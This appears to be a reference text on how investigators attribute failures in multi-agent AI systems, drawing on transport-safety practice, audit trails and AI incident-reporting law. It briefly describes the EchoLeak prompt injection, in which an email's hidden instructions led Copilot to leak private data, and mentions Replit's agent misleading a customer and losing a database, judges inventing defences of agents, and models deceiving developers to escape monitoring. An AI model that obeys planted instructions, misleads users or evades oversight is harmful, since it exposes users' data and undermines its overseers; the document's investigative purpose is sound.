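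The requirement fits coordination failures poorly. In one run that Cemri and colleagues describe, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent didn't tell the supervisor what format the username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the team failed after repeated login attempts. Either agent could have prevented this. Under the Who&When definition, the blame goes by convention to whichever agent missed its chance first.

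*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets labelers give a failure several labels because its causes may interact. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private and adds failure types missing from Cemri's list, such as an agent never discovering what another agent could have done for it. Such an omission is hard to assign to a step because nothing happened.

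Replay can handle joint causes if the investigator changes several steps at once. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides again. Repeating both decisions lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Repeating only one, while keeping the mistake in the other, lowers it by 70 points. The two separate effects therefore add up to 140 points, the same double counting as in the trading-venue example. Shah also uses the Shapley value to divide the credit, which gives the two steps about 44 and 45 points.

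For five failures in *ReplayRCA*, none of the 13 models proposed a repair that worked. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot correct. But the failed repairs don't prove this, because all the models may have missed the right action.

To separate the agents from the infrastructure, an investigator has to change different parts of the run:

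| Change in the replay | Likely cause if the team then succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agent's action | That agent's decision |
| The result a tool returned | A broken tool or bad data |
| A message in the history | Communication between agents |
| The model behind the agents | The model's abilities |
| The software connecting the agents | A rule, setting or bug |

Shah's method includes the first four changes but not the fifth. More than one change may fix the failure, because a careful agent can make up for a broken tool by checking its result. An investigator who tests only changes to agents' actions could find a successful repair and never discover that the tool was broken. Running the task with several different models also helps. If they all fail in the same place, the infrastructure becomes the most likely cause, although models can share a weakness.

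There is good evidence that the surrounding software causes many failures. Cemri and colleagues improved teams' results by changing only the system's design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the gains as 9.4% and 15.6%. *MASLab* (2025) examined wrong outputs from AgentVerse, a system in which a model must first list a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With one fairly small model, formatting errors accounted for 53% of the failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. A more tolerant program might have parsed the misformatted output, so the model's errors and the program's strictness could both be but-for causes.

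Limits on run length can also create apparent failures. Canale and Soulis set aside 31 runs that had reached the maximum number of steps, and found that the agent had already completed the task in 26 of them. They also excluded runs that ended in infrastructure errors. Excluding those errors makes sense for comparing diagnoses of agents' mistakes, but their scores therefore don't measure whether a model would recognize an infrastructure fault.

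*Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, examines coding agents' failures on benchmark tasks and asks whether the fault lay with the agent or with the task, which might have unclear instructions, unreliable tests or a broken environment. Human labelers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929. The best automated judge, which could run code and repeat the tests, reached 0.833. This is much better than the scores for finding the exact failing step, but choosing between agent and task is easier.

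Weaker judges tended to blame the task too often, inventing plausible defenses of the agent instead of finding the cause. If a company used such a judge to decide what to repair, its engineers could end up looking for faults in working tests while the agent kept making the same mistake.

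## How much proof an attribution needs

Transport investigators have worked for decades on how to name a cause when the evidence is incomplete. They disagree about how sure an investigator has to be and whether to single out one cause. Both questions come up in AI incidents, where attributing the incident to agents or to infrastructure determines who has to make changes.

### Probable causes and contributing factors

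The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other transport, and ends each investigation by stating a *probable cause*. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), a report by Australia's transport investigators, the ATSB, quotes the Board's manual, which defines probable cause as whatever "most probably caused the accident to occur". The manual also includes the but-for test. The Board lists contributing factors separately.

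In March 2024 the containership Dali lost power and hit a bridge in Baltimore, and six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*, the probable cause of the collision was a blackout caused by one loose signal wire. The bridge's lack of protection against ships contributed to the collapse, and the lack of a quick way to warn the workers contributed to the deaths. Tying each factor to a particular outcome is good practice in AI investigations too, because what starts an incident is often different from what makes it worse.

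Investigators have some choice about which factor to name as the probable cause. The Air Current (2026) notes that the Board has often named the acts just before an accident and listed institutional failures as contributing. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review for the research organization RAND, had recommended a broader statement of causes. The Board has recently moved in that direction. A Boeing 737 Max 9 that lost a door plug in flight in January 2024 was missing four bolts, but the Board named poor training and oversight at Boeing and weak enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the probable cause.

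The Board did much the same after a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, writes that the helicopter's crew twice reported having the airliner in sight. The crew did not hear the controller's full instruction to pass behind it because somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment. The probable cause, which FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes, begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, putting the infrastructure ahead of what the crew and controller did.

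The Board's analysis also lists factors that did not contribute, including weather, fatigue and mechanical faults. The Board rejected short staffing as an explanation because enough people were on duty to split the job, although the tower was below its staffing target and one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. Readers can check an attribution much more easily when investigators name the other explanations they tested.

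The NTSB sometimes identifies what failed without establishing why. In its report on a 2015 cockpit fire, it named the windshield wire that had failed but said the failure was "due to unknown reasons".

### How sure an investigator has to be

The NTSB does not apply a fixed standard of proof when it calls a cause "probable." According to the RAND review, as quoted by the ATSB, the "hotter" an investigation was, the more certainty the Board and the companies involved demanded, at times approaching proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

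The Australian investigators call something a contributing factor if, without it, the accident or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. They define "probably" as a likelihood above 66%. This threshold was a compromise, because a very high standard would leave few findings beyond the last mistakes before an accident, while a low one would produce findings that many people consider weak.

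Judging one link at a time lets investigators trace causes further back, but the uncertainty accumulates. If there is a 67% chance that a shift roster made a ship's officer fatigued, and a 67% chance that the fatigue caused the officer's mistake, the chance that the roster caused the mistake may be only 45%. ATSB accepts this because it aims to prevent accidents, and remote factors are often the most useful to fix.

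Readers can easily misunderstand such findings. After an airplane crashed at Lockhart River, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that weaknesses in the aviation regulator's oversight had helped the operator's safety problems go undetected. The regulator's head publicly denied that the regulator had caused the pilots' errors, which the bureau had not claimed.

Emergent interactions are harder to attribute with confidence because they are by nature long causal chains. If investigators are 90% confident in each of ten independent links, they can be only about 35% confident in the whole chain. They can often do better by testing the interaction as a whole, for example by interrupting it once and checking whether the failure stops.

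### Checking an explanation for gaps

Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University turned the but-for test into a procedure called Why-Because Analysis. Sanders describes its two checks in *Why-Because Analysis*. Investigators first list the relevant events and conditions, and draw an arrow from one to another if the second could not have occurred without the first. They then check whether the causes they have drawn for each event would inevitably have produced it, and if not, they conclude that a cause is missing.

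In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer found such a gap in the NTSB's statement on the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. An engine had torn off during takeoff, and the damage retracted the slats on the left wing and disabled two warning systems. According to the statement, the wing then stalled and the plane rolled. But simulator tests had shown that pilots could still control the plane above the wing's new stall speed of 159 knots, so the retracted slats did not make a stall inevitable.

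The pilots slowed down, as their procedures required, because they had no warning that this speed was now too low. The body of the Board's report explained this cause, but the statement of probable cause left it out. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, also omitted it from its public account and wrote that the stall warning system exceeded industry standards. People who read only the summaries would have missed that the hardware failure brought the plane down through the actions of pilots who were following their procedures.

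These checks find gaps in reasoning but can't verify the facts. RVS, the Bielefeld research group, also offers a formal proof method for checking that a graph is correct and relatively complete, but the result depends on what investigators put into the graph. When the facts leave several possibilities open, Ladkin and Loer recommend describing each one precisely so that engineers can guard against them.

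The graphs also can't contain loops, so an investigator must draw each round of a feedback loop separately. The ten rounds that took a book about flies to $23 million would need twenty boxes, each with an arrow from one of the two pricing rules. The graph would be correct, but readers might not realize that the price would have kept rising.

### Accidents without a root cause

Other safety researchers object to looking for a main cause at all. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, argues that accidents result from several factors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that investigators' model of accidents influences which data they collect and which causes they find. Treating an accident as a chain of events works well when a physical part breaks, but less well when every part behaves as designed and the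 combination is unsafe.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators who follow her approach ask which limits on behavior should have held, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and what information was missing. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, MIT OpenCourseWare notes on an investigation method based on her work, warns of "root cause seduction", in which people who find one cause feel in control, fix the symptom and have the same accident again.

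This is useful advice for a marketplace of AI agents, where somebody should ask who could have limited prices and whether those people could see prices rising. But it doesn't settle which of two explanations is right, because even if everyone from the programmer to the regulator contributed, an investigator still has to find out which changes would have prevented the failure.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and events move too fast for people to intervene. In such systems, small failures will eventually combine into an accident, even if everyone works carefully. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Large groups of AI agents that share accounts and act within seconds seem to fit his description.

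Critics object that this view can excuse faults that somebody could have fixed. Nearly every large system is complex, so a company could blame complexity after almost any failure, and it's hard to say what evidence would prove the company wrong. Perrow considered accidents of this kind rare and thought that most had more ordinary causes. His argument, like the sandpile theory of blackouts, may explain why a company should expect accidents, but an investigator who finds a specific cause, such as an untrimmed tree, still has to report it.

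### What a simulation can show

Researchers who suspect an emergent interaction often build an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which many programs follow set rules, and show that it produces a similar event. This shows that the interaction could have caused the incident, but not that it did, because other mechanisms may produce the same result.

Suppose a share price falls by 8, 4, 2 and 1 points in successive seconds, and each share sold lowers the price by the same amount. In one model, each wave of selling leads other traders to sell half as much in the next second. In another, a single program sells half of its remaining shares every second and nobody reacts. Both models match the data exactly, and in both the total fall approaches 16 points. They differ in what else they predict:

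| Observation | Traders react to one another | One program sells |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that sell | Many | One |
| Prices reach traders a second late | Each new wave comes later | No change |
| Half of the reacting traders are absent | Falls of 8, 2 and 0.5 points, about 10.7 in total | No change |

Published models of market crashes leave a similar ambiguity because they produce crashes or large price swings from different causes: two fast traders in the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, crowded strategies in the model by Johnson and colleagues, and randomly chosen orders in the model by Virgilio and Parco Espinoza.

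Records of individual accounts could help tell these mechanisms apart. If crowding is the cause, many accounts should sell after the same recent pattern of prices, and crashes should become rarer when traders use more varied strategies. If a few fast traders are enough to cause a crash, they should do most of the selling, and a small drop should be harmless when many slower traders are present. If random orders are enough, the type of order an account sends should not depend on what others have just done. These predictions count for more if researchers make them before looking at the data, because a model with many adjustable settings can fit almost any past crash.

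Engineers can measure how generators and power lines behave and check a grid model against data from ordinary days, so the European panel's simulation is good evidence that low inertia was not the cause of the Iberian blackout. Simulations of market crashes deserve less trust because the rules their traders follow are mostly assumptions.

### Weighing rival explanations

*Bayes' rule* combines new evidence with what investigators believed beforehand. In its odds form,

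odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose that nine out of ten earlier failures on a marketplace for AI agents came from faults in its software. When prices there suddenly soar, the odds are 9 to 1 for an infrastructure fault. Investigators then find that nearly every price change came seconds after a rival's and at a steady ratio to it. They estimate that they would see this pattern 80% of the time under interaction and 4% of the time under a software fault, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds for interaction go from 1 to 9 up to 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20/29, or about 69%. (All the numbers are invented.)

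That result barely meets the Australian investigators' standard of 66%, which here requires a likelihood ratio of about 17.5. The investigators would need a ratio above 9 to call interaction more likely than not, and 171 to be 95% sure. A simulation that reproduces the price curve adds no evidence if a rival model reproduces it equally well, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

Investigators can overstate the result by counting the same clue twice. If they multiplied by 20 again for a second chart of the same prices, they would get 98% without learning anything new.

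They can also overlook a third explanation. Suppose that, before the evidence, there was a 10% chance that one person was secretly running all the accounts, which would produce the pattern as often as interaction would. The other 90% is still split 9 to 1, giving 81% for a software fault and 9% for interaction. After the evidence, the probability is 39% for interaction and 43% for a single operator. Interaction is still more likely than a software fault, by 20 to 9, but it is no longer the most likely explanation.

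### Whether to presume a mundane cause

Investigators have good reason to presume a bug, a bad setting or a person's mistake until the evidence points elsewhere. Such causes are common, and engineers can often test for them quickly by reversing a recent change. If investigators wrongly blame interaction between agents, hundreds of owners may have to restrict their agents while the real fault stays in place and causes the next failure. The company that runs the system may also welcome a finding of interaction because it spreads the blame.

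However, the presumption of an infrastructure fault can confirm itself. Investigators who look for a mundane cause will nearly always find one, because a missing safeguard usually passes the but-for test. Each fault they record makes the next investigator more confident in the presumption. If they are wrong, the feedback loop between agents remains and can start again, perhaps on another company's system that never had the bug.

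Operators also have to act before anyone knows the cause. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives the Board's usual target for an investigation as 12 to 24 months, which is far too long to leave a marketplace unprotected. Suppose limiting the agents for a few months would cost $4 million and prevent $20 million in losses if interaction was the cause. The limits are worth imposing if the probability of interaction is above 20%, although a probability just above 20% is too low to justify reporting interaction as the cause.

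Investigators should therefore test the ordinary explanations first, because those tests are usually easy to run. If the results are inconclusive, they should not accept an ordinary explanation by default but report the cause as undetermined, as the NTSB did for part of the cockpit fire.

### Four grades of proof

The following scale is this reference's own synthesis. It applies to claims of interaction and claims of an infrastructure fault alike.

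| Grade | What it requires | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with the data | The suspected cause was present at the right time and could have produced the recorded events | A record showing that the effect came first, or that the cause was absent or too weak |
| Favored over named rivals | Evidence that is clearly more likely under this explanation than under each rival | A rival, old or new, that predicts the same evidence equally well |
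| Supported by a natural experiment | The suspected cause changed for an outside reason, and the outcome changed as predicted | Another change at the same time, or an admission that the opposite result would also have counted as support |
| Confirmed by replay or by changing one factor | The outcome changes when investigators change this factor, and not when they repeat the run unchanged | An unchanged run that doesn't reproduce the incident, or a change that also affected something else |

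Most simulations reach only the first grade, which is still useful for ruling out explanations, such as a mistyped order as the cause of the May 2010 crash. Attributing that crash to the large sell order reaches the second grade when compared with attributing it to Sarao's spoofing. The sudden price cut on Amazon was a natural experiment, but Moltbook's shutdown falls short of the third grade because Li treated opposite results as support. Cloudflare's engineers came close to the fourth grade when they restored an older file and service recovered, but they had no unchanged run for comparison.

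The grades describe kinds of evidence, so a careless test can be worth less than a careful comparison. For example, a replay with five runs may easily mislead. Investigators also need to grade each claim separately, because they may have confirmed what triggered a failure but have only a plausible account of how it grew.

Even the fourth grade shows only that a factor was necessary under the conditions of the test. In the invented trading-venue example, an investigator who changed only the agents or only the rule would have confirmed one cause and missed the other.

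### What a claim of emergence has to show

A failed search for bugs is some evidence of interaction, but how much depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 for an infrastructure fault, as before, and there are no other explanations. If the search would have found an existing fault 80% of the time, finding nothing raises the probability of interaction from 10% to 36%. If it would have found one 95% of the time, the probability rises to 69%. Few investigators could show that their search was that thorough, especially since a bug can disappear when engineers turn on debugging tools, as one did at Anthropic.

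A claim of emergence needs positive evidence that the agents responded to one another and not just to the same outside signal. If trading agents all sold at once, for example, investigators could rerun each agent on a recorded feed that stays the same whatever the others do. If the agents still all sell at once, they were following a common signal.

Investigators should also check that no agent produces the outcome alone, and explain what made the disturbance grow. If they can put a number on the growth, such as the factor of about 1.27 per round for the book about flies, they can predict how weak the reactions would have to be for the growth to stop, and then test the prediction. Cutting the connection between the agents should also end the failure without any change to the system's rules.

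It is harder to show that the infrastructure wasn't also necessary. If the same agents fail in the same way on systems with different rules and software, the interaction probably doesn't depend on one particular rule or bug. If they fail on only one system, the interaction may be real but also depend on something about that system, and the finding should name both. To support an infrastructure claim, investigators need to replace the agents with very different ones and check whether the system still fails.

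## Records, access and reporting rules for AI incident investigations

Most of the tests that support the higher grades of proof need records kept before the incident. When US regulators investigated the stock market crash of May 2010, they had no single record of who had placed and cancelled orders. They responded by creating the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US shares and listed options. Nothing similar exists for AI agents, and the CAT's history gives some idea of what building it would take.

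### Following an order from firm to firm

Before the CAT, the SEC mostly asked brokers for "electronic blue sheets", which list completed trades but leave out changed, forwarded or canceled orders. Regulators could combine them with the exchanges' own records, but this was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

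The CAT tracks an order from start to finish. Suppose a fund asks its broker to sell 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, then cancels 100 of the 400. Each firm reports what it did under its own order numbers. The CAT's operator links these numbers into a chain and gives the chain one identifier. Another identifier represents the customer, so regulators can follow one customer's trading across brokers.

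These identifiers could help settle the dispute over mini flash crashes. Researchers could not tell whether a burst of trades came from one large order or from ten algorithms reacting to one another. In the CAT, a single large order would trace back to one customer, while the algorithms' trades would probably trace back to several. The database would also show who canceled their offers and when. But it is for regulators, so the academics who have studied these crashes can't check it themselves.

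The CAT would help less with the 2010 crash. It doesn't cover futures, and the fall began in the E-mini. It also doesn't record which price feed a program used or why the program withdrew its offers, the evidence Aldrich and colleagues found missing.

### Fourteen years of building

The SEC proposed the CAT in 2010, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA had to build it. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, says that in 2020 the SEC was so frustrated with their pace that it threatened them with financial penalties. The exchanges and FINRA reported that the CAT was complete in July 2024.

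In 2016, the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The exchanges and FINRA run the system through a company, CAT LLC, which puts the latest 2026 budget at about $147 million (CAT LLC, 2026). The exchanges and FINRA also lent the project $915 million, most of which it has not repaid.

The estimate was too low mainly because it assumed the CAT would receive 58 billion records a day. In early 2026, it received an average of 788 billion, almost 14 times as many. With 252 trading days a year, the estimate works out at about $3.80 per million records and the latest budget at about $0.74, so the system is much cheaper per record than the SEC expected. A cost estimate for a similar database for AI agents could easily be too low for the same reason, because nobody knows how many messages agents will exchange in ten years.

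Part of the recent savings came from storing less data. The SEC now allows the operator to delete data after three years, and some market makers' quotes after six months. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the government generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case. Navinder Sarao was arrested almost five years after the 2010 crash, and a case about shares could take just as long.

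The SEC has also removed customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators now have to ask the broker who is behind a customer number. The American Securities Association's *ASA Urges SEC to Eliminate Personal Data Collection* calls for abolishing the number too.

### Whether to keep it

In April 2026, the SEC opened a review of whether the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was worth keeping. CAT LLC argued that regulators had no fallback, because FINRA had retired the older system in 2021. Better Markets pointed to enforcement cases, including an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of an asset manager's orders, which SEC staff uncovered with CAT data.

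Michel and Kruse (2026), in a comment published by the Cato Institute, want to abolish the CAT, arguing that regulators reconstructed the 2010 crash without it. Staff did publish their account within five months, but researchers were still finding overlooked faults in the data six years later. But the CAT could not settle most of what remains in dispute, so the 2010 crash is a weaker argument for it than its supporters suggest, and smaller crashes in single shares are a better one.

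SIFMA wanted to keep the CAT database but change who pays for it. It said brokers bear at least 80% of the cost but have no vote. It argued that the SEC has little reason to limit what it asks for because it largely controls the system and pays nothing. SIFMA also warned that trading in tokenized shares could move outside exchanges and brokers, where the CAT would not record it.

The SEC has since adopted much of this plan in a proposal. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the SEC proposed on November 20 to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, wrote that the transition would probably last until late 2027. CAT LLC had warned that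 Congress might provide too little money and that the SEC does not own the system.

### Records for a single AI agent

For AI agents, the most detailed list of useful records comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They divide possible causes into three groups:

- *System factors* are choices that developers made beforehand, such as training data, training methods, standing instructions and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects a model to its tools.
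- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool, excessive access or a web page with hidden instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes behavior and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

They then list the information that would help test each kind of cause. The table gives a selection.

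| Information | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|
| User's request, web pages and other outside information | Contextual |
| Logs of the scaffolding | System |
| The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions | All three |
| System documentation and a log of changes | System |
| Tool versions, state, errors and access | Contextual |
| Exact model version, settings and random seeds | All three, mainly through replay |

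Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Public reports established that Copilot's filters had not stopped the attack, but not whether the model mistook the email for a request from its user or recognized the difference and complied anyway. The first would call for marking outside text more clearly, and the second for different training. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

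Investigators have to treat a model's written reasoning with some caution, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer. It is better evidence than a later confession, since the model wrote it before acting, but investigators still need to test it by replay.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports contain the exact model and tool versions and a redacted log. They recommend that developers keep the full log, the history of changes and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and show these to investigators on request. For the Kiro outage, the developer's records would include the unpublished exchange between Kiro and the engineer.

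### Records for several agents

The framework follows one agent from its inputs to its actions. It can include several models inside one product, but another company's agent appears only as a source of outside information. An investigator could therefore examine every agent in turn and find nothing wrong. With the two booksellers on Amazon, for example, neither program's log would show an error, and an investigator would have to compare the two logs to see the cause.

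The earlier cases suggest what investigators would need in addition:

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting identifier for each agent and its owner | Are these many agents or one operator? | Four busy accounts on Moltbook |
| Synchronized clocks | Which action came first? | Power plants in Spain |
| Every message and price an agent received | Did agents follow each other or a common signal? | Trading firms' data feeds in 2010 |
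| Model, instruction and software versions | Did agents act alike because they shared a model or instructions? | Moltbook's checklist |
| Permissions in force at the time | Could the system have blocked the action? | Kiro |
| Dated changes to rules and settings | Did the infrastructure change just before the failure? | Cloudflare's database |

The identifiers have to work across companies, as the CAT's customer numbers do. If every platform numbers its agents separately, one owner with agents on five platforms looks like five owners.

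If two clocks may each be wrong by up to *e*, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only if their recorded times differ by more than 2*e*. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the November proposal would require most trading firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of the federal standard. To establish the order of two events at different firms, investigators would then need recorded times more than 100 milliseconds apart, a gap in which the fastest traders could react more than 30 times in succession.

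Message numbers can often establish the order of events when clocks are too imprecise. Suppose agent A's log shows a price cut at 30 milliseconds past noon, and agent B's shows a cut 60 milliseconds later. If each clock may be off by 50 milliseconds, B could have acted first. But if B's log also records that B had read message 712, in which A announced its cut, before cutting its own price, A must have acted first. That still doesn't prove influence, because B might have cut its price anyway. An investigator could test this by replaying B's decision many times with and without message 712.

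A replay also requires the saved state of the surrounding system. When agents from several companies have shared a marketplace, no single company will hold all of that state.

### Privacy, secrets and storage

Companies often delete complete logs because they contain users' private messages. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The first of the three Claude faults began on August 5, 2025, and Anthropic published its full account 43 days later. If the 30-day limit applied, an outside investigator who started on the day of publication would have found conversations from the first two weeks already deleted.

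Keeping everyone's logs for longer would stop them from being deleted before investigators need them, but it would greatly reduce privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer only where an incident is more likely or would do more damage, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Companies could also stop routine deletion as soon as they suspect an incident. Replacing names with numbers helps protect privacy, but attackers can sometimes still identify people.

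Text itself is cheap to store. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, each with 66 steps, and that the conversation grows steadily to 400 kilobytes by the end. A log that saves the whole conversation again at every step takes about 13 terabytes a day. Saving each new piece once takes 0.4. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 30 days of logs would cost about $7,900 a month the first way and $240 the second. Copies of the files and databases that agents work on could take far more space, and so could the linking of records from different companies, which the CAT has to do every day. (The numbers are invented.)

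Trade secrets are harder to deal with, since an investigator may need the scaffolding code or direct access to the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the company's offices or through a special interface, so that the model never leaves the company. This protects the company, but outsiders have to trust the investigators, just as they have to trust much of the Spanish government committee's analysis of the blackout.

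A company can make later tampering with its log detectable. On the day of the incident, it can calculate a *cryptographic hash* of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and give the code to a third party. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents, but it lets an investigator check a year later that the company has handed over the same log. It can't show whether the log was complete to begin with.

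### What counts as one incident

Companies and regulators don't agree on what to report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare existing definitions of an incident and find that some include near misses while others require actual harm. They also ask when one incident ends and another begins. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 could count as one incident, because users experienced a single decline in quality, or as three, because each had its own cause. Which count a researcher needs depends on whether they are counting causes or affected users.

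Dates are ambiguous too. The European Commission's draft reporting form asks for an "end date" without defining it. For Amazon's October outage, the end date could be when DynamoDB's address was repaired or when customers' services worked again, many hours later.

Nobody has settled who should watch for incidents that involve several companies, since each sees only its own part. Automatic monitoring isn't enough even within one company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and monitoring software the rest. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how a report should describe the contributions of several interacting systems. The OECD's proposed form does include a question about whether more than one system was involved.

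Reporting forms differ in how much detail they require about causes. Under the Commission's draft, companies first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the root cause in a final report. The OECD asks early whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The Commission's approach seems safer for disputed incidents, because a company's first guess can easily become the accepted explanation. Cloudflare, for example, would have wrongly reported an attack if it had filed in the first hours of its November outage.

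### What the law requires

The main laws apply to companies that develop or provide AI systems. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay |
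| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, in the version announced in December 2025 |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York planned for its law to take effect a year later. The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the Act's reporting deadlines may not yet apply to every provider.

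Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. Until the provider has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This restriction is useful because engineers who repair a system in a hurry can destroy evidence.

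Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, went furthest on causes by calling for signatories to report the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. It did not explain how to do the analysis or which records to use.

California requires a company only to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it briefly, without analyzing the cause. The law covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York adopted the same definition after dropping an earlier one based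 on 100 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

None of the reporting duties that Sidhu and colleagues describe gives outside researchers a right to see raw logs. California also exempts the reports from its public records law. Outsiders will therefore mostly depend on what companies and regulators decide to publish.

Few of the AI incidents described earlier would have led to a mandatory report. The Kiro outage interrupted a tool for tracking spending, which is not critical infrastructure. Replit's agent misled a customer, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. Losing a company's database might count as serious harm to property in Europe, but a coding agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

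These laws fit interactions particularly poorly, because each company reports on its own system. If ten companies' agents drive up a price together, all ten can truthfully report that their agents worked as designed. The companies may still have to report under the EU's definition, which includes the word "indirectly", but nobody has a clear duty to combine the reports.

### Who should investigate

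A company that investigates its own incident has the best access to the evidence but also the most to lose from the findings. Among the alternatives Ezell and colleagues compare, public databases accept reports of any incident but lack logs, while governments can demand logs but have barely started doing so. Ezell and colleagues want governments to set up secure reporting channels and build the technical skill to investigate causes, as governments have in aviation and finance.

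An independent body like the NTSB could investigate AI incidents, with the power to demand records from every company involved but not to fine them. The investigations of the Spanish blackout support both parts of this design. The government's committee was hampered because it couldn't demand records, and the European panel could concentrate on causes because it left liability to others.

The most common worry is that regulators may not have enough people who can analyze an AI agent's failure, given how well AI companies pay. The European panel offers a partial answer, since it borrowed specialists from the industry and put two from unaffected grid operators in charge. That would be harder in AI, where a handful of competing companies employ most of the specialists.

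Companies may also record less if they fear that investigators' findings will help someone sue them. In transport, US law addresses this by barring the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits over damages. A similar rule for AI would work best with a minimum standard for logs, because investigators can't obtain records that a company never kept.

An investigating body could leave logs with the companies and collect them after an incident, much as the SEC did with blue sheets. This would address the objection that a central store of logs would attract hackers. Randall reports that the American Securities Association's president called the CAT a "honeypot" for this reason. Leaving logs with the companies would also be cheaper and more private than a CAT for AI agents. But it would be slow if each company kept different records, so regulators would have to agree on identifiers, clock accuracy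 and a common format beforehand.

The body would also have to choose which cases to investigate. If it waited for deaths or major damage, it would miss most interactions that stopped on their own. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries study near misses systematically and that AI has no widely used system for doing so. A price spiral that stops after three rounds could be a good case, because the logs are short and the companies have less reason to fear a lawsuit.
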